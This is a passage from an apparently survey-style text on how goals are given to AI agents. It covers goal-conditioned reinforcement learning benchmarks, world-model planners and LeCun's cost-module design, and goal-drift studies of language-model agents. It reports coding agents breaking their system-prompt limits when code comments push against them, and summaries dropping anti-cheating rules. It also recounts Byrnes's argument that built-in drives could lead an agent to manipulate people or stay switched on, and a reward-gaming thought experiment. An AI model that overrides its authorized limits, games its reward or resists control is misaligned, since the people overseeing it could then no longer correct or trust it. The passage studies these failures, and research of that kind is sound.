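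An edit can go wrong because different reward functions can produce the same vector *z*, and hence the same behaviour. A vector of two numbers cannot distinguish all possible combinations of 19 independent rewards. Suppose B gives the same output for a doorway with an intact vase and a doorway with a broken one. If both states are equally common in the data, a penalty for the broken vase changes *z* exactly as the same penalty for the intact vase would. The person has written the right reward, but the policy is given a goal close to "avoid the doorway".

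### Learning from recorded data

Running an untrained robot is often expensive or dangerous, so much research on goal-conditioned policies is *offline*, meaning the agent learns from recorded trajectories and cannot try actions itself. Much of this work now uses *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with eight types of simulated environment and 85 datasets. A method's score on each task is its average success rate over five test goals. Each goal is a complete state, which for a legged robot includes more than its target location, although some variants supply only the relevant coordinates.

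The 2024 results include four methods. Imitation learning copies recorded actions, treating the state reached as the goal. Q-learning fits Q(s,a,g), the value of taking action a in state s when the goal is g. The distance method estimates the number of steps between any two states, and in the hierarchical method one policy chooses intermediate goals for another.

| Task (success rate, %) | Imitation | Q-learning | Distance | Contrastive | Hierarchical |
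|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, large maze | 29 | 34 | 86 | 39 | 58 |
| Point robot, maze with teleporters | 25 | 24 | 4 | 24 | 18 |
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 24 | 34 | 75 | 83 | 91 |
| Same, from short recordings only | 3 | 7 | 18 | 11 | 67 |
| Humanoid robot, giant maze | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| Robot arm, one cube | 6 | 68 | 5 | 19 | 15 |
| Robot arm, three cubes | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 3 |

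No method was best in every test. The contrastive critic drops from 83% to 11% when each recording covers at most four cells of the maze, so the agent has to join several recordings to get from start to goal. That fits how it learns, since its positive examples always come from a single recording.

The teleporter maze tests for the luck problem. It is the same size as the large maze, but its teleporters send the robot to one of three exits at random, and one exit is a dead end. The distance method, which assumes that actions have fixed outcomes, scored 86% in the large maze and 4% in this one. A sixth method, GCIVL, which learns only the value of states, scored 45% in both. So asking for a state can go wrong for the same reason as asking for a score, but how much performance drops depends heavily on the learning method.

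Later work has tried to improve how the policy receives the goal. Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, describe a goal by its distance in time from all other states, and report consistent gains across 20 OGBench tasks. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, replaced the learned distances with exact ones computed from the maze. In six of nine comparisons the difference was within statistical error, and the other three didn't all favour the exact distances. Noise strong enough to reverse the order of distant goals lowered success by only 5 to 6 points, again within error. The noise was fixed, so the policy could still tell one goal from another.

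A better description of the robot's own position did help. In the large maze with the four-legged robot, GCIVL's success rose from 32% to 84% when Sakib and colleagues added 256 fixed functions of the robot's coordinates to its observations. GCIVL is a weak method, though, and their contrastive learner already reached 82% there without the change. They tested navigation with known coordinates, so the result may not carry over to camera images or to handling objects.

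Some published OGBench scores are for policies that are not goal-conditioned. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026), for example, uses the benchmark's single-task variants, which fix one goal and write it into the reward. These scores measure how well a method maximizes that reward, not what happens when someone changes the goal.

### Deeper networks

Most networks in reinforcement learning have two to five layers, while large language models have hundreds. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained contrastive agents with far deeper networks from scratch on ten simulated tasks. The agents collected their own data and were scored by how many of 1,000 time steps they spent near their goal.

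| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Arm pushing an object (easy version) | 308 | 762 |
| Four-legged robot, winding maze | 11 | 286 |
| Humanoid walking to a target | 13 | 649 |
| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 |

Performance often jumped when the network reached a particular depth. With 4 layers the humanoid fell or threw itself toward the target, and with 16 it walked. In one maze its performance kept rising up to 1,024 layers, and at 256 it learned to vault over the wall. Deeper networks also took longer to train. Training time for the walking task rose from 1.5 hours with 4 layers to 11 hours with 64, and the maze took 134 hours with 1,024.

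Part of the improvement came from the critic. In the winding maze, the 4-layer critic gave high values to places that were close to the goal in a straight line, even if a wall stood between them. The robot made the same mistake at (3,3), when it pushed against the wall. The 64-layer critic's values reflected distance along the corridors. Better data also mattered. When Wang and colleagues trained deep and shallow networks on the same experience, the deep one did better only if a deep network had collected that experience.

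Other methods give the policy information about walls with less compute. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues, 2026) kept the usual network depth but replaced the goal's raw coordinates with its direction and distance in the space learned by the contrastive critic. During training, the agent also practised on intermediate goals it had already visited. Final success was higher than with the standard contrastive method on seven of nine tasks. On one pushing task it rose from 4% to 55%, while a larger network with raw coordinates reached only 5%. On a task where a robot moves a football, the new method did worse, 13% against 23%, because of the intermediate goals.

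Deeper networks haven't brought the same gains for policies that learn from recorded data. When Wang and colleagues increased the depth of contrastive networks from 4 to 64 layers on three OGBench tasks, performance fell sharply on two and rose slightly on the third. They did not determine why. Poor data is not an obvious explanation, because many of OGBench's recordings come from a noisy expert that covers the whole maze.

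## Planners with a separate cost or reward module

A goal-conditioned policy turns a goal into an action in one step, so a person cannot see the alternative actions or how they compared. A planner with a learned world model searches as classical planners do, but nobody has to write down what each action does, and the goal is in the cost module.

### Planning by sampling

These planners usually rely on two networks. An encoder turns a camera image *o* into a list of numbers, enc(o). A predictor takes such a list and an action, and outputs the list it predicts for the next image. The goal is often another image, o_g. The cost of a sequence of *H* actions is then the squared distance between the last prediction and the encoded goal:

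ẑ₀ = enc(o₀), ẑₜ₊₁ = pred(ẑₜ, aₜ)

C = ‖ẑ_H − enc(o_g)‖²

The planner looks for the sequence with the lowest cost. It can't try them all, because four moves and a horizon of H = 20 already give about a trillion sequences, and a robot arm has infinitely many movements to choose from. Most of these systems use the *cross-entropy method*, which Rubinstein published in 1997:

1. Encode the current image and the goal image.
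2. Draw a batch of action sequences from a probability distribution.
3. Predict the outcome of each sequence with the world model.
4. Score each outcome with the cost module.
5. Keep the best few sequences and refit the distribution to them.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 several times.
7. Carry out the first action, or the first few, then start again with a new image.

Replanning after each action, which engineers call *model-predictive control*, stops prediction errors from building up over the whole task.

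For the robot in two rooms, suppose the encoder simply outputs the coordinates of the robot's cell, so the cost is the squared straight-line distance to the goal. The robot is at (3,2), the horizon is three moves, and in the first round all four moves are equally likely at every step. The planner draws six sequences:

| Sampled moves | Predicted final cell | Cost for goal (7,3) | Cost for goal (1,3) |
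|---|---|---|---|
| right, right, right | (6,2) | 2 | 26 |
| right, right, up | (5,3) | 4 | 16 |
| right, up, right | (5,2) | 5 | 17 |
| left, up, left | (1,3) | 36 | 0 |
| down, left, up | (2,2) | 26 | 2 |
| left, left, right | (2,2) | 26 | 2 |

If the goal is (7,3), the three best sequences are the first three. All three move right at the first step, and two of the three move right at each of the other steps. After refitting, the planner chooses right with probability 1 at the first step and 2/3 at each of the others. The chance of drawing "right, right, right" rises from 1 in 64 in the first round to 4 in 9. The robot moves right into the doorway and plans again. The procedure is the same for a robot arm, except that the distribution is a bell curve for each coordinate of each movement, and refitting changes its mean and variance.

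The last column shows the effect of changing the goal to (1,3). The scores change but the predicted cells stay the same, because the world model has no information about the goal. The best three sequences are now the last three, two of which begin with a move left, so the planner shifts toward moving left without retraining.

A longer horizon also gets the robot around the wall at (3,3). Looking two moves ahead, the planner finds that moving down and then right leads to (4,2), which lowers the cost from 16 to 10. Larger detours need longer horizons, which make the search harder and the predictions less accurate.

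### Robots that plan toward a picture

*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) trained a predictor on recorded trajectories without any rewards. Its encoder was DINOv2, a network already trained on general images, which was left unchanged. The planner was tested on 50 random pairs of start and goal in each of four simulated environments. It succeeded in 98% of cases in a maze, 96% in a space divided by a wall with a door, 92% with a simulated arm and 90% when pushing a block into position. When the wall and door were in positions not seen in training, it still succeeded 82% of the time. With objects of unfamiliar shapes, success fell to 34%.

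*V-JEPA 2* (2025) applied the method to physical robot arms. Its encoder learned from about a million hours of video, and its predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, learned from less than 62 hours of robot recordings without task or success labels. The researchers then tested it on arms in two laboratories that were not in the recordings. To pick up an object and put it elsewhere, the planner received three goal images in turn, showing the arm gripping the object, the object near its destination, and the object in place. It worked toward these for 4, 10 and 4 steps respectively, using the same weights throughout. It succeeded in 16 of 20 trials with a cup and 13 of 20 with a box.

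This is good evidence that changing the goal can redirect a physical robot, but people did part of the planning by supplying the intermediate images. Without those images, the system would have had to plan much further ahead, since moving straight toward the final picture doesn't involve first fetching the cup. It looked only one action ahead, and even so took 16 seconds per action. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. And a person must be able to photograph the goal, which is awkward for a goal such as "keep the kitchen clean".

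In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained the encoder and predictor together instead of starting from an existing encoder. Training them together risks *collapse*, where the encoder learns to give every image the same list of numbers. Prediction then becomes perfect, but every plan has a cost of zero whatever the goal image shows. They prevent this with a penalty that pushes the encodings to spread out in a bell curve. Their model has 15 million weights, trains in a few hours on one graphics processor, and plans up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. One of its test environments is a continuous version of the two-room task.

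Newer systems keep the same loop and vary its parts. *Latent World Models with Monotone Planning Costs for Image-Goal Navigation* (2026) samples only paths that a simple wheeled vehicle could follow. *RoboJEPA* (2026) also plans toward a goal image with the cross-entropy method, and measures how such models improve with more training compute.

### LeCun's architecture

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a more ambitious design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). His agent has six modules. A perception module estimates the state of the world, a world model predicts future states, an actor proposes action sequences, and a short-term memory stores states and their costs. The cost module and the configurator determine what the agent pursues.

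The cost module adds up two groups of terms:

C(s) = Σ uᵢ ICᵢ(s) + Σ vⱼ TCⱼ(s)

The ICᵢ terms make up the *intrinsic cost*, which engineers write and training never changes. For a robot, they might penalize low battery charge, excessive force on its joints, and the sight of a person in pain. The TCⱼ terms make up the *trainable critic*, which learns from the memory to predict later values of the intrinsic cost. The configurator sets the weights uᵢ and vⱼ to suit the task. The planner adds up C over all the states it predicts, whereas the robots above score only the last one.

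LeCun requires that neither learning nor outside modification can change the intrinsic cost, so that the agent doesn't drift toward bad behaviour. The part of the design that most clearly holds the agent's objective therefore can't be edited while the agent runs. Another module, the configurator, changes the weights on the cost terms from task to task. Meta AI listed how to build and train the configurator among the open questions. The fixed terms also protect less than they seem to if the configurator is free to set their weights to zero, because a term with zero weight has no effect.

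Planning this way is slow, so LeCun adds a second mode in which a policy acts directly, without using the world model or the cost. The agent trains this policy to imitate the planner's results, so editing the cost would not change the policy unless the agent retrained it or the configurator adjusted it.

By April 2026 LeCun was presenting the design on behalf of his company, AMI Labs. *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), a set of lecture slides, separates a task cost, which scores the final predicted state, from *guardrail costs*, which score every predicted state on the way. Scoring every state matters because harm done along the way may leave no trace in the final one. The planning is also hierarchical, with guardrails at each level. To get from an office in New York to Paris, the top level might choose "reach the airport" as a subgoal, and the level below would plan how to get down to the street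 and into a taxi.

Suppose there is a vase in the robot's doorway and a guardrail adds a penalty for entering (4,2). The plan "right, right, right" from (3,2) then has a cost of 2 plus the penalty. The best plan that stays in the left room ends at (3,3) and has a cost of 16. With a penalty of 10, the robot breaks the vase because 12 is less than 16. With a penalty of 20, it moves up to (3,3). LeCun calls guardrails both costs and constraints, but only a constraint rules out a plan however well it would achieve the task. A cost can be outweighed, as the penalty of 10 is here. Neither accounts for damage that the world model fails to predict.

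Researchers have built only part of this design:

| Part of LeCun's design | In DINO-WM, V-JEPA 2-AC and LeWorldModel |
|---|---|
| Perception | An encoder, which DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC keep fixed while they train the predictor |
| World model | A predictor trained on recorded trajectories |
| Actor | The cross-entropy method |
| Task cost | Distance to a goal image |
| Intrinsic cost and guardrails | None |
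| Trainable critic | None |
| Configurator | None; a person or the test program supplies the goal image |

The success rates above are therefore evidence about planning toward a picture, not about guardrails or intrinsic costs. The actor also differs from LeCun's main proposal, which was to improve plans by following the gradient of the cost. Zhou and colleagues tried this and found that the cross-entropy method worked better. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) uses a value function to guide the planner, which is a step toward the missing critic, and calls the results of earlier planners of this type promising but still limited.

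### Costs learned from reward

Many agents with world models also learn the cost. The reinforcement learning systems DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and MuZero predict reward along with future states, using a *reward head*, a small network that takes the predicted state as input and outputs a number. DreamerV3 uses the predicted rewards to train a policy, which then acts without the reward head, so the head is not a goal slot. TD-MPC2 and MuZero use predicted rewards to plan while they act, so they do have a goal slot, but it holds an estimate of a goal that somebody else defined.

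A reward head's estimate of the designer's reward can be wrong in places. Suppose the designer's reward is 1 at (7,3) and 0 everywhere else. The head outputs 0.9 at (7,3) but 0.95 at (7,1), because the robot has hardly ever visited (7,1). The planner therefore sends the robot to (7,1), which someone who read only the designer's reward function would not expect. To change the goal, an engineer would have to collect rewards for the new task and retrain the head.

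The reward can also shape the rest of the model. Zhou and colleagues trained DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 on their recorded data without rewards, then used both to plan toward goal images. TD-MPC2 failed every trial in all four environments, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to its need for reward to learn a useful representation. DreamerV3 succeeded every time in the maze and the walled space, but only 30% of the time at pushing the block. Neither system was designed for this test, so the results are weak evidence of how well they work in normal use, but they do suggest that an engineer can't simply replace TD-MPC2's reward head with another cost.

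Costs range from fully written to fully learned. On the grid, the whole cost was arithmetic that a person could check. With a goal image, a person chooses the picture, but a learned encoder determines which other pictures count as close to it. With a reward head, training determines the entire score.

A learned reward can still be a separate component that people maintain. In *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malomgré and Simoens (2026) propose learning a reward model directly from examples of expert behaviour, without training a policy at the same time. They object that current methods learn people's preferences as part of training a policy, so engineers can't reuse the learned preferences in a new model or correct them without retraining. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model and the policy keep adapting to each other, which Malomgré and Simoens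 consider unstable. Direct Preference Optimization puts the preferences directly into the policy's weights. In Malomgré and Simoens's proposal, automated tests look for states that the reward model scores wrongly, an expert reviews the worst cases, and engineers patch the model and test it again.

Some types of reward model are easier to patch than others. If a model scores a state using the most similar stored examples, adding one corrected example changes only the scores of similar states. Such models cope badly with complicated inputs like video. Deep networks handle those better, but correcting one score can change others. Malomgré and Simoens present a research plan with a small illustration, not a tested system. They also suggest using the reward model as a kind of guardrail that discards unsafe action sequences while an agent plans.

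### What to write in the intrinsic cost

LeCun holds that the intrinsic cost determines the nature of the agent's behaviour, but his paper gives only a few sentences on what it should contain. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes, who researches this question, argues that nobody knows what code to write for the intrinsic cost.

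Some of the suggested drives work against human control. If the cost module penalizes low battery charge and the agent predicts that people might not recharge it, the agent has a reason to manipulate them or charge itself without permission. Pain and curiosity create similar incentives. Byrnes doesn't think removing these three drives would be enough, because curiosity may be necessary for learning and many other goals also give an agent reasons to stay switched on and gain resources.

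The drives meant to produce kindness have a different problem, because behavior the engineers don't want can score highly. LeCun mentions finding human company and praise rewarding and human pain unpleasant. Byrnes sketches how engineers might implement this. People watch video from the robot's camera and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether nearby humans are happy or are praising the robot. A network learns to predict the ratings, and the engineers freeze it and install it in the intrinsic cost. If the robot then strapped people to beds and gave them heroin until, delirious, they thanked it for continuing, the network could predict the highest ratings for company, joy and praise. Byrnes uses this example to illustrate the problem and does not predict that it will happen.

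The ratings network would have to score scenes unlike any that people rated, and the critic would have to estimate the cost of plans unlike any the agent has tried. Planning makes this harder because the search selects the plans that score best, including those that score well only because a network is wrong. Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists, since human brains contain something that makes many people kind. He guesses that it would take hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of pseudocode, but says that nobody knows what they are.

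*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (Roman Leventov, 2023) replies with additions to the design. One, an "Altruism Controller", tracks how much of a plan's appeal comes from social terms rather than terms such as power and resources. It is normal for practical terms to dominate when a robot opens a cabinet to look for a knife. If they dominate its plan for the whole day while people are around, the controller makes the agent reconfigure itself and plan again. Leventov also proposes adding parts to the critic that judge whether a plan meets human standards in ethics, science and other disciplines.

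Leventov concedes that the controller could fail, that a robot able to tamper with itself could tamper with any module, and that people disagree about ethics. Byrnes replies that even if only one person's opinions counted, he still wouldn't know what code to write. The controller also depends on the social terms being right. If the ratings network gives the heroin plan the highest ratings, the plan appears to be driven by kindness, so the controller doesn't intervene.

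A commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out a further difficulty: the intrinsic cost probably takes the agent's internal representations as input, not raw video. Byrnes replied that these representations keep changing as the world model learns, while the cost is supposed to stay fixed. For example, suppose the second number in the robot's encoding is 1 when the vase is broken, and the intrinsic cost is ten times that number. If further training makes the second number represent the brightness of the room, the same code will assign the robot a higher cost for being in a brighter room.

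Leventov replies that being fixed is a matter of degree. Even an immutable module changes, very slowly, when engineers release a new version. The high levels of the world model could change just as slowly, so that people and the other modules can keep up. He suggests that these levels might have to stay nearly the same for five years at a time. That would limit the drift, but it would seriously hamper a design that LeCun wants to adapt quickly to new situations.

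Existing planners avoid the problem because their networks stay fixed while they plan. After an update, engineers can also re-encode the goal image with the new encoder. But a frozen ratings network would no longer match the new representations. Having it read raw video would not help with planning, because the predicted states exist only as representations. Engineers would have to retrain the network after every update, so the intrinsic cost would no longer be immutable.

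## Goals written as text for language-model agents

A goal such as "keep the kitchen clean" is hard to show a planner in a picture but easy to give a language model as a sentence. Developers usually put the sentence in the *system prompt*, a block of text that the model reads before anything else. Programming agents also read task files, such as an AGENTS.md file that a team keeps next to its code.

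A program called a *scaffold* turns the model into an agent. It sends the model all the text so far, called the *context*, and the model writes an action, such as a command to run. The scaffold carries out the action, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. After a thousand rounds, the goal may be two sentences at the top of a very long context.

When a language-model agent's goal is written as text, anyone who can open the file can read it, and editing it takes seconds. However, the network that turns the text into actions also has tendencies it learned in training. A short program can check whether a classical planner's plan satisfies its goal formula, but nobody has an equally exact check for a goal written as a sentence.

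### Tasks, limits and values

A written goal can set a task, such as "Take the parcel to the top right cell of the other room", or limit how the agent carries it out, such as "Do not touch the vase in the doorway". It may also describe a value that the developer has already trained into the model, such as "Treat other people's property with care". In Constitutional AI, for example, developers train a model using a written list of principles.

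One way to tell whether a sentence states a task, a limit or a value the model already has is to delete it and see what changes. Without the task, the robot has nothing to do. Without the limit, it may knock over the vase, unless training has already made it careful. Without the description of the value, it will probably behave much as before, because the value is in the weights. Such a description is closer to a statement of the training objective than to a goal slot, and editing it has little effect until the developer retrains the model.

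An agent that complies with "do not put passwords in the code" may do so because of the instruction or because of its training, which complicates any test of obedience. A test can distinguish the two only if the instruction goes against the training.

### Arguments for and against text goals

The case for text goals is mostly practical. People can give an agent a goal it was never trained on, and change that goal without retraining the model. The agent can explain how it understands the goal, or ask when the wording is ambiguous. Developers can also train the model mainly to follow instructions, rather than to hold a fixed list of values. A correction is then another instruction, so a badly worded goal does harm only until someone notices and rewrites it.

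The written goal may not govern the agent, because it is one influence among many. The model also responds to its training, later messages, the files and web pages it reads, and the record of its own earlier actions. How far the goal governs the agent therefore depends on how often these other influences override it. The same doubt applies to robots given written instructions, since some robots do much the same thing whatever the instruction.

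### Goal drift in a simulated trading job

*Goal drift* is an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four language models from 2024 manage an invented firm's share portfolio. The system prompt set one goal, either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Each simulated stock served only one of the two goals. At each time step, which represented one quarter, the agent received messages that pushed it toward the other goal, such as emails from unhappy investors or news of rivals doing better, but none explicitly told it to switch.

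The researchers measured the share of the available budget that the agent put into stocks that fit its assigned goal. The drift score is this share in a run without pressure minus the share in a run with pressure. If the agent puts 90% of its budget into such stocks without pressure and 50% with it, the score is 0.4. This way, the score doesn't count mistakes the agent makes even without pressure.

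After 30 quarters, models given a plain statement of the goal scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. Adding a few sentences that told the model this was its only goal and that it should ignore the other removed most of the drift, so the text had a strong effect only when it named the competing goal and ruled it out.

Emphatic wording was not enough in a harder version, in which the agent had to pursue profit as a means to lower emissions and then notice when to switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four models, never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, with profit phases of up to 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens (word fragments), but it sometimes failed to sell the old ones. When Arike and colleagues asked the agents to state their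 goals at the end, Sonnet never named a wrong one, while GPT-4o mini did in most runs. In this setting, at least, asking the agent was a fair way to find out what it was pursuing.

The length of the record does not seem to be the main cause of drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, most of the drift disappeared. When they replaced the agent's own past replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of such replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a similar result from a simulated vending-machine business with runs of over 20 million tokens. Every model sometimes fell into a loop and rarely recovered, and these failures had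 no clear link to how full the context was.

### Newer models, and what happens after an edit

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading test with models from 2025. Their score, unlike the earlier one, can return to zero if the agent corrects itself:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (aligned − misaligned) / total budget

An agent with 8 million dollars in the right stocks and 2 million in the wrong ones scores 0.2. Over 30 quarters of pressure, all the newer models kept scoring about zero. Only GPT-4o mini, which the researchers kept for comparison, drifted.

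The newer models did worse when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Some models that reason at length before acting named the right goal but did not fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently. This is a risk wherever one agent hands unfinished work to another, since the second agent inherits the first one's behaviour along with the goal. Almost all the models recovered in a simulated emergency room, where the assigned goal was to rank insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. That task needed little more than sorting a queue, so the trading task's greater difficulty may explain part of the difference.

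Another of their experiments comes close to the definition of obedience. After a model had pursued profit for 15 quarters, the researchers changed the goal in its system prompt to low emissions, without a message announcing the change, and gave it ten more quarters to act on the new goal. In a separate test, they left the system prompt alone and followed it directly with a user message that set the opposite goal. They ran this test ten times per model and counted a run as faithful to the system prompt if average drift stayed below 0.2.

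| Model | Took up the new goal after the system prompt changed | Kept the system prompt's goal when a user message contradicted it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini | Yes | In 100% of runs |
| Qwen3-235B | No | Less often than the GPT-5 models, but more often than the rest |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | Rarely |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard | No | Rarely |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | Usually | More often than the standard version |

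A classical planner would always pass the first of these tests. Two of the models continued as if the prompt had not changed, though they may have missed the change rather than resisted it. A new message would have been a more natural way to redirect them, but the agent would then have to decide whose messages to follow. In the second test, several models let a user overwrite the developer's goal. Whether that is a fault depends on who should control the goal. A model's result on one test does not predict its result on the other, and neither reliably predicts resistance to drift. Newer models may well do better on both tests.

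### Limits that oppose the model's training

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, tested limits rather than tasks. Three models each worked through twelve programming requests in a row, with a limit in AGENTS.md that the scaffold copied into the system prompt. In one project, the limit was that code for sensitive operations should reuse an earlier login check to save time. In some runs, the code contained comments in favor of security, ranging from a colleague's friendly tip to an audit notice. The researchers also reversed this, so that the limit required a fresh check and the comments favored speed. They ran each combination ten times per model and used a program to search the resulting code for violations.

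Under pressure, GPT-5 mini broke the limit that favoured speed increasingly often, and by the ninth request it did so in 100% of runs. A second model read its messages and judged these violations deliberate. GPT-5 mini rarely broke the limit that favoured security. When a limit required it to export user records without anonymizing them, it went from never breaking the limit to breaking it almost every time once the comments argued for privacy. Grok Code Fast 1 stopped anonymizing records when comments argued that the raw data were more useful.

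The limit stayed in the system prompt throughout, so these models still had it when they broke it. They usually gave more weight to a value from training that the comments appealed to. Many of the violations look like good judgement, since a careful engineer would also hesitate to export private records after reading an audit notice. But anyone who can add a comment to the code can write such a notice. The projects were small, and the researchers designed the limits to force a choice between two options.

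Cases like this make drift hard to define. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that no general criterion separates drift from acceptable adaptation, such as a change of priorities after new intelligence arrives.

If tests show that a new model does not reliably stay within its authorized scope, the developer cannot tell from that result alone whether the model misread its scope, lost track of it or overrode it.

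### Limits that disappear from the text

A model can read only so much text at once. When the record of a long task exceeds that amount, the scaffold has the model summarize it and continue from the summary, which engineers call *compaction*. If the summarized part includes the goal's limits, the model is in effect rewriting its own goal slot.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) compares five ways of compacting an agent's context, using three frontier models on long programming and research tasks. On one benchmark, the first summary left out about a third of the task's rules against cheating, and each further summary lost more. For the two models with the longest contexts, starting compaction earlier or later made no measurable difference to task scores, so a developer who watched only the scores would not notice the missing rules. A model that loses these rules may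 still not cheat, because it may have no reason to.

*Governance Decay* (2026) suggests that the rules most likely to be lost in summarization are those specific to a deployment, such as a company's own restrictions, while general prohibitions tend to survive. It proposes carrying the rules forward word for word instead of summarizing them. This works only for rules that someone can quote, and it fails if recent text is mistaken for the operator's. Putting the rules in a system prompt that the scaffold always preserves is safer.

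Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, propose going further, with a scaffold that regularly repeats the original task, keeps a separate list of current goals and makes the agent replan when it strays. If the agent keeps straying, the system revises the goal or asks a person. They base the proposal on control theory and do not test it. Repetition should help when the text is missing, but would probably do less for GPT-5 mini, which broke the limit even though it was in its context.

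### Moving the limits into a separate module

Another approach is to stop relying on the language model to enforce its own limits. GRACE, a design by Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, puts an existing agent between two other modules. A *moral module* reads the situation *o* and uses explicit rules to work out a set Φ of permitted kinds of action. The agent then proposes a specific action a′, and a *guard* checks it:

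Φ = Moral(o)

a′ = Agent(Φ, o)

a = Guard(a′, Φ, o)

If the guard rejects the proposal, the agent has to try again. Each rule links a fact to a kind of action, and some rules take priority over others.

Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary therapy assistant that starts with two rules, to protect private information and to follow the patient's wishes. The second rule takes priority. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. Their location is private, so the only permitted kind of action is to protect it, and the assistant does nothing. A human adviser objects that it should have reported the danger, because the harm was foreseeable. The moral module then adds a rule to report foreseeable harm and ranks it above privacy. A person can read the new rule, and adding it did not require retraining the language model.

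The patient then sends the same message with a request not to intervene. Reporting harm now conflicts with following the patient's wishes, and no ranking covers that pair. The rules permit both kinds of action, so the language model chooses. It decides to call for help, and the guard checks that the number belongs to an emergency service. In the most difficult case, the explicit rules leave the decision to the language model they were meant to constrain, until someone adds a ranking.

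Separate rules would not disappear when the agent summarizes its context, but applying them still requires interpretation. Something has to recognise that a message expresses a wish or a foreseeable danger, and a false audit notice could trigger a rule just as it influenced the coding agents.

The therapy example is a walk-through without measurements. The nearest thing to a test is in Dargasz's 2025 thesis on an earlier version of the design, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. A simulated robot had to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. A programmed judge taught it two duties, not to push anyone off the bridge and to rescue people who fell into the water, and ranked rescue first. Over 1,000 episodes, the robot made every delivery and a rescue in all 631 episodes in which someone fell in. It pushed someone off the bridge 44 times,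 which equals the number of episodes in which the two duties conflicted.

The robot therefore followed its rules, including the ranking, and someone who thinks the pushes were wrong can see which line to change. But the simulation labelled each situation with the relevant facts, so the robot did not have to identify them, which is the hardest step with ordinary language. Jahn and colleagues cite two proof-of-concept programs, one of them for language models, and plan to measure how reliably the full system keeps to its rules and how much performance it loses. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents*, by Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues at IBM, demonstrates a similar layer for business software, which checks a language-model agent against written policies at five points as it works, without retraining the model.

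## Whether trained policies obey their goal input

A robot policy can complete its task in most attempts without using its instruction. Standard tests rarely reveal this, because the instruction usually names the task the policy could infer from the scene. Language-model agents respond to the text of their goal, even when something else influences them more, but a policy trained by imitation may never have needed its goal input.

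### How training can leave the goal unused

Suppose someone trains the robot in two rooms to imitate 200 recordings. In half of them it starts at (1,1) with the goal (7,3), and in the other half it starts at (1,3) with the goal (3,3). The first route goes along the bottom row to (3,1), up to (3,2) and through the door. The second goes right along the top row. The routes share no cells.

The policy receives the robot's cell and the goal, and training adjusts it to predict the recorded move. If the policy ignores the goal, the best it can do is average over the goals:

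π(a|s) = Σ_g π(a|s,g) p(g|s)

Here p(g|s) is the share of recorded visits to *s* that had the goal *g*. At (3,1), it is 1 for (7,3) and 0 for (3,3), so the average is the move for (7,3), which is up. The same holds in every recorded cell. A policy that ignores the goal therefore predicts all 1,000 recorded moves correctly, and a policy that uses the goal cannot do better. But if someone places the robot at (1,1) and asks for (3,3), the policy that ignores the goal goes through the door to (7,3).

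Now suppose half of the recordings from (1,1) have the goal (3,3) instead. Both routes are the same up to (3,2), where the robot moves up for (3,3) and right for (7,3). A policy that ignores the goal gives each move a probability of one half there, while one that uses the goal predicts every move correctly.

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, give an upper limit on this advantage. In the notation of the example, it is

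I(g;a|s) = H(g|s) − H(g|a,s) ≤ H(g|s)

H(g|s) is the uncertainty about the goal that remains once the state is known. I(g;a|s) is the information the goal adds about the move, which equals the average improvement in predicting the move when the goal is used. At (3,2), the goal adds 1 bit if the recordings are split evenly between the two goals and 0.08 bits if 99 out of 100 have the same goal. At (2,1), it adds nothing even with an even split, because the move is the same for both goals.

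This argument shows only that training can produce a policy that ignores its goal. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason to expect this in vision-language-action models: the instruction supplies a few dozen tokens to the network, while the camera images supply hundreds or thousands.

### Taking the instruction away

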